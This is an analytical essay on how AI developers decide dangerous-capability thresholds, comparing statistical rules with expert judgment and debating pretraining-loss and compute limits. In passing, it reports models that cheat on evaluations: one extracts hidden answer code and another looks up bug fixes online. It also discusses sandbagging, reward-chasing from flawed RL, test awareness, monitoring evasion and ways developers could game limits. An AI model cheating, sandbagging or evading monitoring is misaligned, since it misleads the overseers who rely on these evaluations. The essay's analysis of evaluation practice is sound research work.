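Even with a good criterion, three models are far too few to build a rule. Irregular had also given GPT-6 Astra and Sol sets of smaller tasks. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Sol scored 85%. On simulated network attacks they scored 100% and 94%, and on evading detection 52% and 51%. With one success and one failure, any test on which the successful model scored higher will seem to work. Even a cut-off of 51.5% on the evasion tasks would correctly identify which of the two models could break into Zero Energy, although the one-point difference is almost certainly meaningless.

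That problem should shrink as AISI tests more models, including those from other companies. AISI could eventually compare results from the quick tests that developers run before a release with results on full simulated networks, and use the comparison to set cut-offs for the quick tests. A rule based on those cut-offs would be actuarial in the strict sense, at least for predicting success on simulated networks.

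Breaking into a simulated network is close to breaking into a real one because both run much the same software, and AISI can delete the simulation afterward. Testers can't do the same for novel biological weapons, because a new pathogen has no harmless copy. To demonstrate the whole capability, they would have to make the pathogen and find out whether it spreads and kills people. Instead, they test parts of the task, such as whether a model can predict how a harmless virus's shell will assemble, or whether graders find a team's written plan feasible.

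Known weapons are a somewhat easier case. Novices could try to grow and handle a harmless organism with a model's help, and their success would be evidence about CB-1 because many of the laboratory techniques are the same. CB-2 concerns weapons that don't exist yet, so it's hard to say which harmless task would be similar enough. Anthropic had no laboratory evidence on Mythos 5's designs in June. Such evidence would have helped, but a design that works in a harmless virus might still fail in a dangerous one.

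### Changing models and movable scores

Even a good record of past models would go out of date, as medical risk scores do. It would probably happen sooner, because AI models change much faster than patients. For example, AISI found that the gap between freely downloadable models and the best ones had narrowed since 2025. But it warned that this was "not predictive" of whether the downloadable models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

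Some clinicians worried that a formula from elsewhere wouldn't suit their patients. Grove and Meehl replied that if the formula was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several other places, it would probably still be more accurate than the local clinicians even if it lost 10% in the new setting. This argument assumes there is no particular reason to think the new patients are very different from the old ones. AI developers often do have reason to think a new model is very different from earlier ones. For example, Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and a model released only months later succeeded in every run it finished.

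Tests change too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Suppose a developer had found that models scoring above 80% on the old version were dangerous. If the developer used the same cut-off on the new version, it would clear a model that had scored 100% on the old one. The developer would need a new cut-off but would not yet have any outcomes to base it on.

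Developers can also affect their models' scores more than most people in the classic studies could affect their own. The Minnesota freshmen in Sarbin's study, for example, didn't choose which aptitude test went into his equation or how many times to take it. An AI developer trains the model, chooses the tests, writes the prompts and decides how much effort to put into getting a high score, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

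This can distort a rule even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data to make it safer, and its virology score falls from 85% to 60%. The model is probably less dangerous. But any record linking scores to danger would come from models trained on those papers, so nobody could tell from the record whether a score of 60% still indicates the same level of danger. The new model might, for instance, recall fewer facts about viruses but be just as good at working from papers that a user gives it.

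### The same gaps weaken experts

These gaps undermine the argument for rules, but they don't support overall judgment, because experts also need past cases and feedback. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's 1952 reply to doctors who said statistics were useless because each patient was unique. Hill said that a doctor's own experience would then be useless too, since it also consists of other patients. Grove and Meehl similarly argue that each practitioner has a "subjective equation" that may transfer to new cases even worse than a formal one. A red-teamer who tested five models last year has, in effect, fitted an informal equation to five cases without finding out whether the verdicts were right.

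These decisions mostly lack the two conditions Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition, a regular environment and good feedback. Experts' recent forecasts aren't reassuring either. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer, and Thesis9 adds that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year. These specialists work in the area of AI risk where feedback is best, so people judging novel weapons, who get almost no feedback, are unlikely to be better calibrated.

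A committee might reply that average accuracy doesn't matter because it makes only a few determinations a year, each about a different model. Grove and Meehl answer this objection with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between a six-chambered revolver with one live round and another with five. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but would be foolish to ignore the odds. The example is a good reason to care about error rates in one-off decisions. It doesn't tell a developer which method to use, because the developer, unlike the prisoner, doesn't know the odds for each option.

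Experts may still have one advantage when data is lacking. Someone who understands why a task is difficult can sometimes foresee what a new model will do without a record of similar models. A developer that relies on such an understanding should be able to state the theory behind it and what that theory predicts. Confidence from years of working with models isn't enough. Grove and Meehl attribute "considerable professional narcissism" to clinicians who assume they can beat the formula without having tracked their own accuracy.

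Neither rules nor expert judgment can therefore be the default choice. When the two are equally accurate in ordinary practice, people usually choose the rule because it's cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That saving matters little to a company that makes a handful of determinations a year and spends enormous sums on each model. The choice has to rest on findings that hold without outcome data.

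### Findings that don't depend on outcomes

| Finding from the research | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Experts judge the same evidence differently at different times | Yes, and developers can measure it without outcomes |
| Experts give the same piece of evidence different weight in different cases | Yes, though outcomes are needed to tell which weight is best |
| A formula that copies a judge often does better than the judge | Probably, if the judge's weights are roughly right |
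| Equal weights do nearly as well as the best weights | Partly, if experts know which way each piece of evidence points |
| A particular cut-off or set of fitted weights works | No |
| Rules are more accurate by a particular amount | No |

Inconsistency is the easiest of these to study. A developer could give two separate panels the same file of evidence, with the model's name removed, and ask each whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the panels disagree, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of files, their average error rate across all the files must be at least 10%. It could be much higher, since the panels may also agree on wrong answers, but the developer could calculate this minimum without knowing the right answer for any file.

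Researchers could even invent the files by taking the evidence from a few system cards and varying it, raising a virology score in one file and adding a failed laboratory exercise in another. Two hundred files would be enough to estimate how much weight a panel gives to each kind of evidence. Researchers could also use them to check whether the weights change over time, as they may have when Anthropic lengthened its list of disqualifying weaknesses for CB-2. If a panel in September counted a model's made-up estimates against it, and a panel in June had ignored them in the same file, the difference would have to come from the panels.

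The same ratings could be used to train a formula to imitate the panel's judgments. Grove and Meehl suggested something similar for clinics without outcome records. Staff would record the arguments for and against a decision at case conferences, or pool experts' opinions through several rounds of revision, and turn the result into a formal procedure. Grove and Meehl expected the procedure to do at least as well as the experts and "probably somewhat better". That expectation is reasonable, though the formula would also copy any mistake the whole panel shares.

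Equal weights don't have to be fitted to data, but someone still has to decide whether a higher score on each measure suggests more danger or less. That is easy for a virology score, which should never make a model look safer as it rises. It's harder for a model's tendency to refuse requests in testing, because frequent refusals might mean that the model is safe or that the testers never saw what it could do. In Grove and Meehl's review, simple sums of raw scores also did worse than formulas with fitted weights. Those formulas have the best record, but a developer can't fit the weights without data on outcomes.

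The measured advantages of rules apply only to the cases that produced them. The 10% average gain in the review by Grove and colleagues, for example, comes from studies in which someone could check the answers. A developer could have good reasons to adopt a rule for CB-2, but neither the developer nor the committee that the rule replaced could honestly attach a percentage like that to it.

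## What rules could decide capability, and how would they fail?

A developer that wants to decide by rule must choose what to measure, how to combine the measurements and where to set the cut-off. Most possible rules follow one of four designs.

| Design | Inputs | Procedure | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trigger | One measurement, such as a virology score | The model has crossed the threshold if the measurement passes a cut-off | The model becomes dangerous in a way that the measurement doesn't capture |
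| List of conditions | Several measurements, each with its own cut-off | The model has crossed only if every condition holds | One insensitive test clears a dangerous model |
| Unit-weighted score | Several measurements on a common scale | Average them and compare the result with one cut-off | A saturated test turns a trivial gap into a large one |
| Fitted index | Many scores, with weights that a statistical procedure estimates | Compute the index and compare it with one cut-off | The index follows general ability, which may not match the danger |

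All four are mechanical. None would be actuarial today, because nobody has the outcome records to support the cut-offs.

### Triggers and lists

A single trigger is the easiest rule to state and check. Anthropic and OpenAI use triggers for individual tests, but only to prompt a closer look.

Lists of conditions set a higher bar for declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, and that bar can be far too high. Suppose a developer has four tests whose errors are independent, and each test catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless ones.

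| A model has crossed if | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All four tests flag it | 66% | 0.2% |
| At least two tests flag it | 99.6% | 18% |
| Any test flags it | 99.99% | 59% |

Requiring all four flags misses a third of the dangerous models, even though each test is good on its own. Requiring two works much better here, and is a tally like the one Burgess used for parolees. With real tests, the rules' results would differ less because the tests' mistakes tend to coincide. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms might go unflagged by all four. If the mistakes always coincided, all three rules would catch 90% of dangerous models and flag 20% of harmless ones.

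Anthropic's reasoning about CB-2 resembles an unwritten list of this kind. If any one disqualifying weakness keeps a model below the threshold, a model crosses it only when it has none of them, so Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach when it added two more in September.

### A unit-weighted score for five models

An average lets strong results on one test make up for weak results on another. The table gives invented data for five models. The virology task is a percentage, the expert rating runs from 0 to 4, and the uplift figure is the number of extra laboratory steps that novices complete with the model's help.

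| Model | Virology task | Expert rating | Uplift | Average standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1.0 | 2 | −1.29 |
| B | 40 | 1.0 | 4 | −0.82 |
| C | 50 | 2.0 | 6 | 0.00 |
| D | 70 | 3.5 | 8 | 1.23 |
| E | 60 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.88 |

The three measures can be put on a common scale by subtracting the five models' mean from each score and dividing by their standard deviation. The virology scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model D gets (70 − 50)/14.1 = 1.41. D also gets 1.58 for its expert rating and 0.71 for uplift, and the average of the three is 1.23. If the cut-off is 1, only D has crossed the threshold. Equal weights are reasonable because, as Dawes found, the exact weights seldom matter much when higher scores on every measure predict more of the outcome.

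Now suppose the developer adds a biology quiz on which models A to E score 97, 98, 98, 98 and 99. The mean is 98 and the standard deviation is 0.63, so E's one-point lead puts it 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, further than on any of the informative measures. With the quiz included, E's average rises to 1.06 and D's falls to 0.93, so the rule now flags E and clears D.

If the quiz has 100 questions, the score of a model that gets 98% right in the long run will typically vary by about 1.4 points between sets of questions. So luck on a single question could decide which model gets the stronger safeguards. A committee would probably notice that the quiz was useless, but a rule treats the scores the same way whether or not the test is any good.

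The developer can prevent this by fixing the scale beforehand. If human experts' scores on the quiz have a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer can divide by 10 for every model, and E's extra point adds only 0.1. A fixed scale also keeps D's score from depending on which other models are in the table. When a developer standardizes against whatever models it has, the average is always zero, so adding a few weak models makes D look more dangerous and adding strong ones makes it look safer, even though D helps a novice just as much as before. But rescaling can't restore the information lost when a test saturates, so someone still has to find a harder test.

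### Fitted indexes

A developer can't fit weights to outcomes it doesn't have, but it can fit them to the test scores themselves. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is built in this spirit, as is Anthropic's AECI. A standard method for building such an index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and assumes that the model's expected score is

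1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores. When a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, the curve is nearly flat, so even a large difference in capability should barely change the score. Saturated benchmarks therefore have much less influence than in the standardized average.

The index is still imprecise for a yes-or-no decision. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 161 and 162, with similar intervals. A cut-off of 162 would put Fable 5 above the line and the other three below it, although the data don't show a clear difference between Fable 5 and the others. The best models on the index have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, so a six-point interval covers about five months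 of progress.

The choice of index can also change a rule's result. Fable 5 scores 169.9 on AECI, more than seven points above its ECI score, so a limit of 165 would stop it on AECI but not on ECI. Testing conditions can differ between models scored on the same index. In its recent comparisons, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

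A larger problem for capability determinations is that these indexes measure general ability. A developer that removed virology papers from its training data might make a model much less useful for weapons work without changing its index score. An index is easier to defend for automated AI research, where the concern is closer to general ability.

### How unequal mistakes set the cut-off

Whichever design a developer picks, it needs a cut-off and, as with the reoffenders, the right one depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards that the model didn't need. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *pM*, and treating it as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The developer should therefore treat the threshold as crossed when

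*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a dangerous capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for applying safeguards is a probability of danger of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Applying safeguards to 100 models that each have a 6% chance of being dangerous would, on average, cause 94 false alarms and prevent six misses. Those six misses would be as bad as 114 false alarms, so the safeguards are justified for each model even though they will probably turn out to be unnecessary for any one of them.

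The calculation assumes that safeguards prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only half, the benefit of catching a dangerous model is half as large, and the cut-off rises to nearly 10%. Developers and their critics will also disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should set the cut-off at 1%, and for a novel weapon even that ratio may be too low.

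In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) make the same kind of choice without giving a ratio. They want a rule for deciding which uses of computing power count as improving AI capabilities, so that companies could agree to limit them. They would rather wrongly count an activity than wrongly leave it out. They point out that counting everything a company does would meet all their requirements, but they reject that rule, partly because it would leave the company no exempt computing power for safety work. False alarms also do harm, and a preference for caution doesn't set a cut-off until somebody estimates how much.

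The formula also requires a probability, and none of the four designs produces one. A virology score of 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance that the model is dangerous. Without outcome data to convert scores into probabilities, a developer has to ask experts for a probability and apply the fixed cut-off to their answer. Even a perfect record on 20 models can't show that a method wrongly clears fewer than 5% of models. A developer that sets a 5% cut-off therefore makes clear which risks it is willing to accept, but it may still accept higher ones by mistake.

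### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began a public debate about whether to limit AI development by a single number, pretraining loss. Large language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text and code. In reinforcement learning, it then practices tasks such as solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

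Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. Testers run the model on a text it hasn't seen and record the probability *q* that it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *q* over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. That model's perplexity would be 2.

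*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 22 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. The post includes OpenAI's own figures, of a kind that AI companies rarely publish. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki suggests "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone might be a successor to today's method of checking the reasoning that a model writes out.

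Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's dataset reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Reaching the limit would therefore not show that a model has any particular capability. The limit would still make developers wait until protections are ready, which is part of the purpose of a capability threshold.

Loss has advantages as a trigger. It reduces broad ability to one number, and it is available before reinforcement learning begins, which gives a developer time to prepare. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

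In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. From there, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new pace, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old one.

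The bend may be partly an artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the trend, but notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. A limit on loss would have captured almost none of that improvement.

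### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important problem with a rule based on loss is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures in detail.

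| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model. Epoch AI's index ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order, so Anthropic's choice of index doesn't explain this mismatch.

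These examples are strong evidence against loss as a complete measure of capability, but they come from 2024 and early 2025, when reasoning models were new. Kaplan's own figures for 2026 fit Pachocki's view better. Seven Claude models from June to November, three of them unreleased, have both a loss and an AECI score, and the two measures rank only one of the 21 pairs differently. In that pair, an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4). Some of this agreement is expected because newer models tend to be better on both measures. But it suggests that loss can be a useful warning as long as companies don't greatly change how they train models after pretraining.

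Kaplan argues that under a limit, companies would take smaller pretrained models and put far more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Intense reinforcement learning can magnify the effects of a badly designed reward, so that a model learns to chase a high score. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

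Anthropic also compared four models that went through this later training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan admits this evidence is weak. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's opposite worry, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

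Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The list is sensible, but it isn't yet a rule, because someone would still have to decide whether one bad measurement is enough to stop development or whether several must agree. As the four invented tests showed, that choice can matter more than the quality of the tests.

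### Gaming

A developer can stay below a capability limit by making the model less capable or by making the measurement less informative. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the second method. Suppose a company trains a very capable model never to output the letter Z. Whenever a Z comes next in the test text, the model gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on that letter, −ln 0, is infinite. Its average loss is then infinite too, and the model complies with any rule that sets a minimum loss.

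That would be easy to spot, but subtler versions are harder to catch. Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or adding other goals to next-token prediction. Either could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. To lower a general capability score, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors are more likely to detect a false report.

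That comparison is a little too favorable to capability scores. A company could give evaluators the model with poor prompts or few tools, while customers worked out how to get more from it. Kaplan is still right that a measure is safer when the developer has a commercial reason to do well on it.

Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ask what auditors should do if a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once, or changes how it divides text into tokens. The company could have good technical reasons for either change.

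The companies' loss figures are already hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 180. If one divides the text into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60, but both have a loss per character of 0.18. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments aren't hard, which is true for this problem if everyone also uses the same test text.

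The four designs differ in how easily a developer can game them. A company can avoid a single trigger by lowering one number. A rule that requires every condition to hold is no harder to game, because the company can choose whichever condition is easiest to keep unmet. With an average, the company has to lower the total, but that may not take much. On the scale set by the five invented models, model D would fall just below the cut-off of 1 if its virology score dropped from 70 to 60. A rule that any one flag can trigger is the hardest to game, but it produces many false alarms.

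Larsen and colleagues think that auditors could catch much of the gaming by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining a model to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. They support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though they consider it weaker than other proposals. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit then ended, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, in which case the limit would come too late.

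### Training compute as a screen

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a single trigger, 10²⁶ training operations, to identify frontier models, whose developers then take on safety duties. This is a sensible use of a crude measure because the laws treat a model above the threshold as worth a closer look, not as dangerous. Developers can also estimate how much computing power a model will need before they train it, whereas they can't get a virology score until there is a model to test.

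A screen can be useful despite many false alarms, but it has to catch nearly every model that deserves a closer look. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is starting to miss some of them. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single training run. Computing power remains essential to AI research, but companies use a great deal of it on experiments and on producing training data. A threshold for a single run doesn't count the experiments.

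Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer.

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This tenfold cut would help for a while, but if training methods became three times as efficient every year, in about two years developers could stay below the new threshold and still train models as capable as those trained at the old one today. Legislators would need to keep lowering the threshold, or let an agency do so.

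Every rule that relies on past measurements becomes outdated. Reasoning models changed how much capability a model has at a given loss. According to 机器之心, METR also found that loss fell faster in 2026 but OpenAI's ECI scores didn't speed up to match. Relying on benchmarks doesn't avoid the problem, since METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer can replace an old test or refit an index, but each change also lets it choose a more convenient cut-off.

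### What a rule offers in return

Despite these faults, a rule makes decisions easier to predict. A developer that knows the limit is a loss of 0.70 can forecast when its models will reach it and start work on safeguards in time. It can't plan this way if the decision depends on when its specialists stop judging a model's ideas unoriginal.

Outsiders can also check a rule if they have its inputs. OpenAI measured its losses on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Publishing the code wouldn't solve this, because later models would probably train on it and their losses would then be misleadingly low. A third party could instead keep a test text secret and run every company's models on it. Larsen and colleagues think such a shared dataset would be fairly easy to build.

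A written rule also leaves less room for convenient reinterpretation. A company can still change the rule, as Anthropic did when it redefined "high concern" for its DNA-synthesis test, but anyone can compare the two versions and calculate which earlier models would have had a different result. If a committee gradually becomes more lenient, there may be no written record of its old and new standards to compare.

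The argument over loss shows how useful this openness can be. Within two weeks of Pachocki's post, critics had found a pair of models that a limit would have ranked in the wrong order, several ways to cheat, and a flaw in comparing companies. They could do this because the proposal was a number with a stated direction. It would take much longer to test the claim that a model falls short of "world-leading specialists".

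## What do experts add when tests are saturated or new?

A statistical rule depends on the quality of the scores it uses. When a test has saturated, or is so new that nobody knows what a score on it implies, developers have to ask experts what a model can do. But experts have often underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much models would help people with practical work.

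### How accurate have experts been about AI?

In early 2025, experienced programmers misjudged how AI affected their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-source developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of the 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

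The developers had done the work themselves and still misjudged whether AI made them faster or slower, probably partly because no one did the same task both with and without it. A developer who finished in two hours with AI never learned how long the task would have taken otherwise. Experts who judge how much a model would help a weapons program can't compare the same program with and without the model either.

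In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with newer tools and 57 developers, which did not find the slowdown again. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though neither estimate clearly differs from zero. METR thinks the real gain was larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most.

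Developers could still tell, to some extent, which tasks suited AI. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, compared with 6% overall. But developers were bad at predicting how much time AI would save. Surgeons showed a similar weakness when they overestimated their patients' risk of death.

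Knowing about past errors may make people more cautious. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. Their answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

Biologists also expected too much practical help from AI. In mid-2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only internet access, and the rest also had AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete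 all three tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% in the group without AI.

The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group. They also predicted that 30% of the novices without AI would succeed, more than four times the actual share, which suggests that much of their error came from overestimating novices rather than AI. People who have done laboratory work for decades may forget how hard it is to learn. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, came closest with 16%.

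Only about nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. At 95% confidence, the AI group's true success rate could be as high as 13%, which is still less than half the median forecast.

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants, who included 46 experts, thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

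Forecasts missed by at least as much in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

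Todd's misses aren't independent, because faster progress made many of the forecasts wrong together. Forecasts over a shorter period have done better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were nearly right about a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test.

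| Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of early-2025 AI on programming time | 38% less (machine learning experts) | 19% more | Expected too much |
| Novices who complete three laboratory tasks with AI | 27% (all forecasters) | 5.2% | Expected too much |
| AI matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030 (most participants) | April 2025 | Expected too little |
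| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September | Expected too little |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI's respondents) | 40.7% | About right |

A test score depends on the model and the testers. Practical help also depends on whether the user asks the right questions and can carry out the advice, which may be why forecasters' errors went in opposite directions. The pattern is rough, because forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on people finding the models useful.

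A developer therefore can't correct expert opinion by always adding or subtracting a margin. It also can't pick the group with the best record, because superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial but were among the furthest off in Todd's comparison. Someone who expected AI to matter less than others did would have got both results without special skill.

### What do experts notice that a score leaves out?

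Experts can notice when a test score reflects something other than the skill being tested. Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, read transcripts of a programming test and discovered that o3 had gone online to find how other people had fixed the bugs it was supposed to fix. Its score therefore partly measured its ability to look up answers. A rule based only on the score would have counted those fixes as programming skill.

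How evaluators score such shortcuts can greatly change a result. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

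METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. But a model that cheats may also have been able to do the task honestly, so the rule can understate its ability. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Recognizing that the rule had stopped working required people who knew the tasks, but their knowledge wasn't enough to determine the right number.

Testers can also make a capable model look weak. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from a test called ARC. The official harness, the software that runs a model during the test, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from its memory. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of removing it, the score of a model called Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With a cut-off of 25%, Sol would have passed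 or failed depending on its memory settings.

A developer has more reason to look for such faults when a score is inconveniently high than when it is low. It would be fairer to have experts check the transcripts and the harness before anyone knows whether the score is above the cut-off.

Experts can also identify the step in a dangerous task that an AI model still can't do. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides bioterrorism into stages and uses a six-parameter model to estimate their effect on the overall risk. The inputs include past cases, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists. If an AI model gives excellent advice on planning an attack but novices still can't grow the virus, more planning tests would reveal little, while a laboratory trial could change the conclusion.

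An expert who names the step where a model would fail turns a general doubt into a claim that others can test, but experts sometimes name the wrong step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 of their collaborators before giving AI agents research projects. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. The agents completed all the engineering but failed to choose good experiments or abandon bad ideas.

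Experts also build the tests that replace saturated ones. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in practical laboratory work. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. The experts' average matches the 0.221 cut-off that Anthropic's recent models all pass easily.

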